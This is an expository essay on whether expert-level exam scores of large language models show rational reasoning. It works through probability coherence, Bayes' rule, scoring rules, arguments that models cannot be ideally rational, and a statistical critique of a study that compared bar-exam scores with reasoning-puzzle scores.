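# Expert-level accuracy and consistent rational reasoning in large language models

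## What rational reasoning means and what an exam score measures

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to answer or continue whatever a user types. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have tested these models on the exams that doctors, lawyers and financial analysts take, and the best models now score as well as or better than human candidates. Rational reasoning is a separate matter. Philosophers, economists and psychologists call reasoning rational when a person's beliefs and choices meet general standards, mainly from logic, probability theory and decision theory, and stay the same unless something relevant changes. A high exam score seems to be evidence of such reasoning, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the exam measures and what counts as rational.

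Suppose a model has passed a medical licensing exam. A doctor enters a patient's notes and asks how likely the patient is to have a blood clot in the lung, and the model answers 20%. A colleague enters the same notes in a new chat and gets 45%. The model still passed the exam, but at most one of these estimates can be correct given the notes, and the doctors cannot tell which.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, showed a model the current condition of intensive-care patients, together with an earlier estimate of the risk that each patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and left the current condition unchanged, the model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, is far smaller than the models that score highest on medical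 exams. A careful doctor would also give some weight to an earlier estimate if it rested on observations missing from the current notes, but Zeng and Zhang had made these estimates up. No one could have learned from a passing exam score that an invented number in the prompt could change the model's answer this much.

### What an expert-level score records

On Japan's national medical examination, "expert-level" accuracy means scoring far better than a beginning doctor on a written paper. New graduates of six-year medical courses sit the exam to get their licence. It has 400 questions, mostly multiple choice, and about 90% of candidates pass. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models released in 2025 on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams, with web search disabled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5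 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. On the larger part of the 2025 exam, the models got around 290 of 300 points, while the average student got about 230, according to a preparatory school's figures. The pass mark was 221.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores, at least on the 2025 exam. The health ministry published that exam's questions and answers in late April 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model did significantly worse on them than on the 2019 questions.

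A score like this tests how much medical knowledge a system can draw on and whether it can apply that knowledge to a short, tidy case with one official answer. Some of the questions require several steps of inference. A physician and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers that came with an explanation and sorted them into three groups: 32 misread images, 31 selections of more options than the question allowed, and 15 failures to pick the most urgent next step.

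However, an exam score omits most of what we would need to judge rationality. A model that is 51% sure of the right option earns the same mark as one that is 99% sure. Liu and colleagues asked each question once, nearly always in a fresh chat, so the score doesn't reflect whether a model would give the same answer again. Answers are marked only against the official key, so contradicting another answer loses no points in itself. The score also barely reflects how harmful a mistake would be. About ten questions contain "taboo" options, and a candidate who picks more than three of those fails outright (the models picked none), but otherwise a dangerous mistake and a harmless one on the same question lose the same points. Liu and colleagues think the models would probably do worse in practice than on licensing questions, because real patients arrive with several illnesses at once and incomplete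 histories.

### Norms for belief

A norm of reasoning is a standard for how one ought to reason, whatever the subject. The oldest such standard is logic. If every patient on a certain drug needs a blood test, and Mr Ito is on the drug, then he needs a blood test. Anyone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion has made a logical error, even if they have made no medical one.

Few medical beliefs are certain, and probability theory is the norm for reasoning about the rest. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false must sum to 1, and that for any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku,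 Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers turn such identities into tests. They ask a model for each probability, subtract one side of the identity from the other and see how far the result is from zero. Someone whose probabilities violate these identities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by that person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

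Probability theory also governs how beliefs should change, through a formula called Bayes' rule. For example, suppose 5 in every 1,000 people have an illness. A test detects every case, but it also comes back positive for 15% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill?

The tempting answer is 85%, or something near it. Counting people gives another. Among 1,000 people, 5 are ill, and all 5 test positive. Of the 995 healthy people, 15% test positive as well, which is about 149. That makes roughly 154 positive results, of which 5 belong to ill people, or about 3%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

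P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = (1 × 0.005) / (1 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.995) ≈ 0.032

The base rate, 5 in 1,000, is how common the illness is before any evidence about the individual is considered. The positive result raised the probability more than sixfold, but from a very low starting point. After a second positive result, the same calculation would use 3% in place of the base rate and give about 18%, if the errors of the two tests are independent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) writes the rule in this repeated form, in which the probability after one experiment becomes the starting point for the next.

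None of these norms guarantees truth, because coherence is agreement among a person's own beliefs or choices, while accuracy is agreement with the facts. A doctor who gives influenza a probability of 90% and its absence 10% is coherent even if the patient turns out to have something else. If the doctor instead says 80% and 40%, the probabilities are incoherent, but the doctor will still get the mark if the exam question asks for the most likely diagnosis and influenza is correct. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Filbry and colleagues keep calibration separate from coherence because calibration relates stated probabilities to the world.

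### From belief to action

*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common division between theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, and practical rationality, which concerns decisions. The standard norm for decisions is to maximise expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, one multiplies the value (utility) of its outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ), where θ is the unknown state, such as ill or healthy, x is the evidence and u is the utility.

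In the screening example, suppose that leaving an ill person untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. If p is the probability of illness, the expected harm is 1 − p for treating and 9p for doing nothing, so treatment is the better choice only when p exceeds 10%. The rational decision is therefore to hold off after one positive test (3%) and to treat after two (18%). A doctor who takes the first result to mean 85% will treat at once. That decision is rational given the doctor's belief, but the belief is wrong. Another doctor with the same utilities might work out the 3% correctly and treat anyway, which is a failure of practical rationality alone.

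The two doctors look the same from the outside, which makes it hard to test which one a model resembles. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that a single choice fits many combinations of probabilities and losses. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one chat and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, though the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

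### Four meanings of "consistent"

Researchers who call a model consistent can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

Test-retest consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Language models can fail at this because they normally pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. Total scores can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, took the same 335-question paper five times and got between 201 and 208 right each time, but between a fifth and a third of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. Recent models are much more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), twelve models each received the same query ten times per clinical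 case, and eleven of them made the same decision all ten times on at least half of the cases. Consistency still drops with harder answer formats. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, recent models repeated their answers on 93% to 94% of single-answer questions but on only 72% to 84% of questions with several right answers.

Invariance means that an answer stays the same when the question changes in ways that should not matter, such as a new wording or a different order of options. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested twelve models on the same medical facts written in clinical prose and in two other voices. Average accuracy was 63.5% with clinical prose, and 54.6% and 53.1% with the other two. The models were small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the drop is weak evidence about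 how far accuracy would fall in the leading systems. Within that range, though, the larger models were not clearly less affected.

Coherence, the third meaning, is the logical fit between answers to different but related questions. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses the simplest case, in which a model gives the probability that a claim is true in one request and the probability that it is false in another. Finally, people call a model consistent when it does equally well across tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, answered 98.2% of the easy Japanese questions correctly and 87.2% of the difficult ones. This gap doesn't violate any norm of rationality, but uneven performance limits what a score on one kind of task can predict about another, which is why some researchers pair professional exams with reasoning puzzles.

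Tests based on different meanings of rational reasoning can give very different results. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports three checks on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Its answers badly broke the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 in 10.9% of cases, and they shifted badly under rewording in 12.5%, but they departed badly from Bayes' rule in 58.8%. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the Bayes check combines several probabilities and so leaves more room for error. Still, a test that only reworded the questions would have made the model's probabilities look much better than they were.

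A model can also be consistently wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) calls this "reliable incorrectness" in clinical question answering. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that neither repeatability under identical conditions nor agreement across different prompts correlated with diagnostic accuracy in the older models they tested.

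Doctors who consult a language model need a number that does not depend on which chat they happened to open. That is a practical reason to ask the model for coherence, though the philosophical objection to doing so has some force. Two chats are separate runs that share no memory, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* acknowledges that the axioms of probability do not by themselves require two separate reports to agree. On this view, the doctor and the colleague who got 20% and 45% have in effect consulted two advisers.

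Other evidence suggests that the picture of many unconnected advisers is too pessimistic for the best models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening for kidney disease. For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict outputs they had held back. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. This standard of coherence is looser than the probability axioms because it allows some numerical disagreement between answers.

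### The same argument about people

Psychologists had this dispute about people before it arose about machines, and most of the tests now in use come from their work. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main positions. From the 1970s on, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people depart from the norms in predictable ways. People judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind or because it resembles a stereotype, and their estimates shift towards an initial number (the pattern that Zeng and Zhang found in their model). They handle base rates especially badly. Physicians were once given a problem like the one above, with a base rate of 1%, a test that detects 80% of cancers and a false-positive rate of about 10%. About 95 in 100 of them put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%, when the right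 answer is about 7.5%. Even in people, then, a medical qualification is a poor guarantee of sound probabilistic reasoning.

Herbert Simon had offered a milder view of such failures. Under his idea of "bounded rationality", people settle for methods that are good enough because their memory, attention and time are limited. Gerd Gigerenzer went further and disputed the standard used to judge their reasoning. He argued that simple rules of thumb often work well in the situations where people use them, and that when a puzzle makes such a rule look foolish, the failure may reflect the puzzle more than the person's reasoning. The screening problem gives him some support, since people do much better when they see counts of patients instead of percentages.

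Keith Stanovich's position is the most directly relevant to exam scores. He separates the mental ability that intelligence tests measure from the disposition to reflect, to question a first answer and to care whether one's beliefs fit the evidence. A person who lacks this disposition can be intelligent without being rational. A model's exam score may relate to its rationality as an intelligence score does in people, but this is an analogy and needs its own evidence. The other positions are also hard to apply to models. A model's limits differ from those of a tired doctor, and a shortcut that works well on exam questions may not work on a hospital ward.

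### Competence and performance

Gigerenzer's complaint about puzzles is one case of a wider problem with inferring ability from test results. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, arguing that a model that breaks a norm in one test may have the underlying ability but fail because of the test's wording or method. They cite experiments in which models chose between gambles almost perfectly when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without that step, the models chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities. More recently, Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated beliefs without extended reasoning, and did far better when they could reason at length and run code.

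The same caution applies to success. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if it was 29, apparently because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Someone who had tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count. An exam score likewise records performance in one format under one set of instructions, and inferring competence from it requires further tests under other conditions. A hospital may care more about performance than competence, because its patients are affected by how one particular model performs with the prompt and settings the hospital has chosen, even if that model could do better with others.

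## Why accurate answers need not be coherent, and how far the two can separate

A forecaster who is certain that frogs will rain on Tokyo tomorrow, and gives every other kind of weather a probability of zero, is coherent. The probabilities sum to 1, and no one can use them to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. The forecaster will almost certainly lose money, but only because the forecast is wrong.

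Language models can also become coherent without being accurate. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small model on facts while penalising it whenever its probabilities for related claims left it open to a Dutch book. The model became far more coherent, but in two of the four training runs its accuracy fell to chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 50%. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer matched the facts.

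Accuracy does limit incoherence. Facts cannot contradict one another, so a forecaster who is certain of every truth and rules out every falsehood must be coherent. A few mistakes can produce only a few contradictions. Suppose a model answers "true" or "false" to each claim in a long list and to its negation. It contradicts itself about a claim only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If 2% of its answers are wrong, at most 4% of the pairs of a claim and its negation are contradictory.

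This limit is of little help with exams, because it requires a low error rate on both halves of each pair. A medical exam has a question about the best treatment but no later question about whether that treatment is wrong. Exam scores constrain the probabilities behind the answers even less. On a question with five options, a model could give the one correct option a probability of 90% and each of the others 80%, a total of 410%, and still earn full marks.

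### De Finetti's dominance result

Scoring the probabilities themselves links accuracy and coherence more closely. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits the mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1974) with the first proof that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

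Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. If it rains, the squared errors are (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, which sum to 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the sum is the same. A second forecaster who gives 0.5 to each outcome gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, and so has a lower total error whatever the weather.

The reason is easy to see if each forecast is plotted as a point, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends. The summed squared error is the squared distance to the end that turns out to be true, so moving to the line reduces the error whether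 or not it rains. With more claims, the line becomes a solid shape with a corner for each possible outcome, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the dominance result from the Brier score to all "proper" scoring rules, which are (roughly) those under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Plain absolute error is not proper, because saying 0.65 lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. The dominance result also fails under absolute error, since the 0.6 and 0.6 forecast scores 1.0 whatever the weather and no coherent forecast does better in both cases.

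*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) sets out de Finetti's two definitions of coherence. The first requires that no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, can be made against the forecasts. The second requires that no rival set of forecasts has a better Brier score in every outcome. The definitions are equivalent for ordinary forecasts of events, but the first concerns practical loss and the second concerns closeness to the truth, which a hospital has reason to care about even if it never places a bet.

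The result guarantees only that *some* coherent forecast does better, and many others do worse. For example, someone certain of rain is coherent but gets a summed error of 2 if the day is dry. The result also doesn't rule out a drop in the share of right answers when probabilities are made coherent. Dragonevskiy moved a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

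### What a little incoherence costs

In the rain example, the rival's advantage of 0.02 is exactly the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.1² + 0.1². The proof by Predd and colleagues contains the general rule, which for summed squared error reads:

error of the incoherent forecast ≥ error of the nearest coherent forecast + (distance between them)²

If the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation sum to 1 + d, the guaranteed penalty is d²/2. That is 0.02 for a sum of 1.2, 0.005 for 1.1, and 0.0002 for 1.02. Small incoherence would therefore barely change a model's result on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that ranks models by Brier score. It would not change a count of right answers unless it changed which answer the model rated most probable.

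The same arithmetic shows how incoherent a model with a good score can be. If the model gives the true claim a probability of 1 − u and the false one v, the two sum to 1 + v − u, and their summed squared error is u² + v². The sum can therefore differ from 1 by up to the square root of the error. For example, a model that gives the true claim 100% and the false one 10% has an error of 0.01, which is very good, but its probabilities sum to 110%. The error would have to be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a sum within one percentage point of 100%.

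A discrepancy that barely affects accuracy can still change whether a patient is treated. In the screening example, treatment was the better choice above a 10% probability of illness. If a model gives 8% in one chat and 12% in another on the same evidence, its summed squared error is only 0.0008 higher than if it had answered 10% both times, whether or not the patient is ill. But a doctor who relied on the 12% answer would treat the patient, while one who relied on the 8% answer would not.

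### Where the incoherence could come from

Researchers have suggested several causes in the way developers build and run language models, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Training is the best-tested explanation. In its main stage, a model learns to predict the next word of one text after another, and nothing checks whether it treats the same claim consistently across texts. Dragonevskiy proves that this can make even a perfect predictor incoherent. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it wrote 80% of the formal passages and 20% of the chatty ones. The best possible predictor will give the claim a probability of 80% when a question is formal and 20% when it is chatty. Someone could ask in a chatty style and buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the claim is true, then ask formally and sell it back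 for 80 cents. They would make 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

Some experiments support blaming the training objective, though not all of them concern coherence. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, as one would expect of a system trained to produce probable text. This result concerns accuracy, and the model is old. Dragonevskiy tested coherence more directly by adding a training penalty when a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same claim different probabilities in two question formats, yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English. The average guaranteed profit from betting on the difference fell from 0.116 to 0.041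 per unit staked, with no loss of factual accuracy. When the training penalised only wrong probabilities, the profit was 0.137. However, the work is a single-author preprint, and with 7 billion parameters the training was less stable and the improvement just missed the target set in advance. Even if the penalty does reduce incoherence, that doesn't prove that the original training objective caused it.

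Rewarding answers one at a time may not be the problem in itself. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chandak and colleagues reduced incoherence in 2025 by rewarding a model for its forecasts of real events, without targeting consistency directly. This is roughly what we would expect from the dominance result, because probabilities closer to the truth leave less room for incoherence.

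Random sampling of words makes repeated answers vary. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4's repeated estimates varied most for events it rated moderately likely and least near 0% and 100%, as people's do. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the two formats still disagreed when Dragonevskiy read the probabilities directly from each model's distribution over possible first words, with no random draw. For 25% of claims in the smallest model and 13% in a 7-billion-parameter one, the disagreement was large enough to guarantee a profit of more than a quarter of the stake.

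In an ordinary chat without a memory feature, a model has no store of beliefs that its conversations share and update. Some also cite this to explain incoherence, but that explanation is mostly conjecture. Two pocket calculators share no memory either, yet they give the same answers. The lack of shared memory can explain why a disagreement between chats goes uncorrected, but something else, such as a difference in wording or random sampling, has to cause the disagreement.

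Checking whether a large set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of claims grows. This practical limit applies to people and would apply even to a system designed for coherence.

### Goldstein's argument that models can never be ideally rational

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that the way language models produce text makes some incoherence unavoidable. A model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the system either takes the most probable word or draws one at random. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's word probabilities would be "semantically coherent", so that they follow the meaning of the questions. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" would be exactly as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the probabilities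 would be uncertain, with no view of the matter taking more than half of the probability.

Suppose Ames, Boyd and several others are running for one seat. In three separate chats, someone asks a model how likely it is that Ames wins, that Boyd wins, and that one or the other does. The model's word probabilities reflect three views of the race:

| Weight of the view | Ames wins | Boyd wins | Either wins |
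|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent, but a system that always gives the most probable answer can take its answers from different rows. It will give 30% for Ames and 40% for Boyd, both from the top row, but only 30% for "either", because the two lower rows both give that figure and together outweigh the top one. At these probabilities, the model should pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if Ames wins and $40 for one on Boyd, and sell a $100 ticket on "either" for $30. It then loses $40 whoever wins, because the payouts cancel. Drawing answers at random is worse, since the model can then give conflicting answers to the same question. A person with the same doubts would average the three views by weight and say 21% for Ames, 25% for Boyd and 46% for "either", which is the sum of the first two.

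Goldstein extends the argument to choices. If a model's word probabilities are spread over several rankings of three options, it can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, with 60% of the probability favoring each choice. Majority votes can form cycles for the same reason. If the model would pay a little for each swap, anyone could take its money by repeatedly offering it the option it prefers to the one it has.

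The examples are correct, but the word "never" depends on the assumptions. The problem in the election case arises because the model chooses among three plausible numbers. A model that averaged them internally and then put nearly all its probability on "21%" would avoid it. Goldstein replies that training on varied text discourages such one-sided predictions. His reply fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers reward whole answers and no longer train the model to match the variety of human writing. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* showed, through repeated decisions, that recent models can be very one-sided. The study did not measure how models spread their probability over percentages, as the election example requires, but it makes wide uncertainty look less inevitable.

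Semantic coherence is an ideal, and Goldstein acknowledges that real models fall short of it. One model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. His argument therefore implies that, given enough uncertainty of the right kind, either the word probabilities or the answers will be incoherent. It seems reasonable to prefer coherent answers. Goldstein sketches how a model might achieve them by settling some questions first and making its other answers consistent with those, though he leaves open whether this could work across a whole language. He expects this to make the model worse at predicting text, but that may not matter to a doctor who wants a usable estimate.

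The argument also works only if the three questions are asked in separate chats. In a single conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, and Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle then prevents coherence. Reasoning models could be coherent even across separate chats, because in each one they can write out the competing estimates and average them before answering. Andrews cites tests by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models that used more reasoning text obeyed the axioms of expected utility theory substantially better.

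How often models are incoherent therefore has to be measured, as Goldstein says about their choices. He still expects incoherence to be routine, because he thinks a model's lapses come from its normal way of producing text, whereas people's lapses are noise or particular biases on top of a general tendency to pursue what they value. But incoherence varies substantially between models that all produce text this way, so the shared mechanism cannot explain all of it. Betz and Richardson argue from experiments in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief, though they trained theirs on carefully designed artificial text, which is more orderly than internet text.

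### Whether coherence is the right demand

A different response is that norms of coherence need not apply to language models. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because no norm of rationality applies to it. On this account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the text correctly, whether or not the text is true, so it has no beliefs and cannot be irrational. If developers then reward truthful answers, the model's internal states come to count as defective when false and can become beliefs, to which coherence norms apply. The account assumes, without trying to prove it, that these internal states represent the world.

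Even if a model has beliefs, it isn't obvious which of its answers have to agree. Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence within that role, because it is unclear whether probabilities should match across roles. Goldstein suggests that each conversation may create a separate agent, which would fit the view that two chats are two advisers. Users also supply different information, sometimes without noticing. A question in technical language may come from a specialist who has already ruled out the obvious causes, and a good adviser would take that into account.

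Dragonevskiy replies to one version of this objection. In the training text, style is evidence about what an author thinks, so a model that lets style change its probabilities makes no mistake as a predictor. But a user who asks about the height of a mountain in Russian instead of English has provided no evidence about the mountain. On this view, answers need to agree because of what people use them for, and only when the change to the question affects neither its meaning nor the evidence.

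The dominance result supports the same demand without any claim about what a model believes. In the earlier example, two doctors entered the same notes and got 20% and 45% for the probability of a blood clot in the lung. If both had got 32.5%, the summed squared error would have been lower by about 0.03, whether or not the patient had a clot. This holds whether the two chats count as one adviser or two, because the hospital relies on both numbers for the same patient. The calculation gives no reason for a doctor's estimate to match what the model says while playing a gloomy character in a novel, since no one will treat a patient based on what the character says.

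## Studies that pair professional exams with reasoning puzzles

Giving the same models both professional exams and reasoning puzzles is the most direct way to learn how exam skill relates to rational reasoning. Alsagheer and colleagues did this in June 2025 with six models that were already old: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from the French company Mistral. Each model answered 1,000 questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a multiple-choice test for people who want to practise law in the United States. The questions covered seven subjects: civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law, evidence, real property and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The models also answered 240 items based on four puzzles from psychology. The researchers ran each test five times over 30 days and averaged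 the results.

Legal scores did not correlate significantly with puzzle scores in any of the six models. Alsagheer and colleagues concluded that the models are "collections of narrow capabilities" and that skill in law does not carry over to reasoning in general, which would make a bar exam score almost no evidence of rationality. Their statistics cannot support this conclusion, and the answer key to one of their puzzles is probably wrong.

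### The puzzles and their answers

In Peter Wason's selection task, a test of logic, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and the A might have an odd number behind it and the 7 might have a vowel. People tend to choose A and 4, the cards that the rule mentions, but the 4 cannot break the rule, which allows consonants to have even numbers too. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which fewer than 10% of people chose the right pair.

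The conjunction task tests reasoning about probability. In one version, Jack is 35, married and has two children, and the question is whether he is more likely to be a university professor or a university professor who plays the piano. The answer is "a university professor", because everyone in the second group also belongs to the first. In the best-known version, the description of a woman called Linda suggests a campaigner for women's rights, and many people rate "bank clerk and campaigner" as more likely than "bank clerk". Nothing about Jack suggests that he plays the piano, so his version is less misleading.

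In the diagnostic base-rate task, depression is three times as common among single young adults as among married ones, and 80% of young adults are married. The goal is to find what share of those with depression are single. The answer is 43%. Among 1,000 young adults, 800 are married and 200 are single. If 1% of the married ones and 3% of the single ones have depression, that makes 8 married people and 6 single ones, so 6 of the 14 are single. Any other rates in the same three-to-one ratio give the same answer. The tempting but wrong answer, 75%, comes from using that ratio alone.

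### A doctor among 995 farmers

The remaining puzzle tests whether a model lets a stereotype override a base rate. In a group of 1,000 people, 995 are farmers and 5 are doctors. One of them knows many medical terms, wears a stethoscope and has a reputation as "an expert in medicine". The model must say whether this person is more likely to be a doctor or a farmer. Alsagheer and colleagues give "farmer" as the correct answer.

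Bayes' rule gives that answer only if the description is weak evidence. In terms of odds, the rule reads:

odds of doctor to farmer = (5 / 995) × P(description | doctor) / P(description | farmer)

The first fraction is 1/199. "Doctor" is therefore the better answer whenever the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a farmer. Suppose it fits four of the five doctors. The result then depends on how many farmers it fits:

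| Share of farmers who fit | Farmers who fit | Doctors who fit | Chance that the person is a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | about 20 | 4 | 17% |
| 1 in 250 | about 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | 4 | 80% |

The official answer is right only if more than about four of the 995 farmers are medical experts who wear stethoscopes, which seems unlikely. A model that answers "doctor" has therefore probably reasoned well but is marked wrong, while a model that has learned to favour the larger group in such puzzles is marked right without weighing the description at all. Alsagheer and colleagues give this item as their example of a stereotype puzzle. If their others resemble it, the scoring partly rewards ignoring evidence.

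The same numbers can make a sound puzzle. Zhou and colleagues describe a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors that includes John, a man who lives in a fancy neighbourhood, expresses himself well, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career. If that description fits 80% of doctors and 10% of nurses, it fits 4 doctors and about 100 nurses, so the probability that John is a nurse is 96%. His being a man may favour "doctor" a little more, but nothing we know about him comes close to favouring it by the 199 to 1 needed to offset the larger number of nurses.

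Another weakness of puzzles about stereotypes is that the statistically correct answer can sound prejudiced. People sometimes make such a judgement themselves but criticise others for making it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to solve a problem of this kind and also judge someone who had given the statistically correct answer. The models showed the same inconsistency as people. A model that can do the arithmetic may therefore still get a stereotype puzzle wrong because of how it was trained to talk about social groups.

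### What seven data points can show

These are the scores that Alsagheer and colleagues report, in order of the models' results in law:

| Model | Average law score | Average puzzle score | Correlation within the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 64.57 | 61.29 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Claude 2 | 59.57 | 67.29 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 55.58 | 38.43 | −0.11 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 41.71 | 34.43 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
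| ChatGPT-3.5 | 36.86 | 38.71 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 36.51 | 31.84 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two scores were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-values in the table match a calculation from seven pairs of scores per model, presumably one pair for each legal subject.

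With seven pairs, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to reach significance. A study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.5, which would be substantial, about four times in five. The 0.29 for ChatGPT-3.5 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.86. The study would probably have found "no significant relationship" whether or not one existed.

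Alsagheer and colleagues also do not explain how they paired seven legal subjects with four kinds of puzzle. No natural pairing exists, since contract law has no more to do with the card task than with the depression problem. Even with a sensible pairing, a correlation within one model would show only whether it did better on the puzzles paired with its better subjects. To find out whether models that are better at law are also better at reasoning, one has to compare different models.

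Across the six models in the table, average law and puzzle scores correlate at about 0.83. ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2 take the top two places on both tests, and Mistral comes last on both. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98. Still, the evidence points in the opposite direction from the published conclusion, and Alsagheer and colleagues observe that larger models did better on both tests. The correlation doesn't prove that legal skill carries over to puzzles, because larger models may improve at each for separate reasons.

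These models were also below expert level. The best of them averaged under 65 on the law questions, whereas the models that took the Japanese medical exam in 2025 got 96% to 97%. The exams differ, but a study in which no model came close to full marks provides little evidence about models that do.

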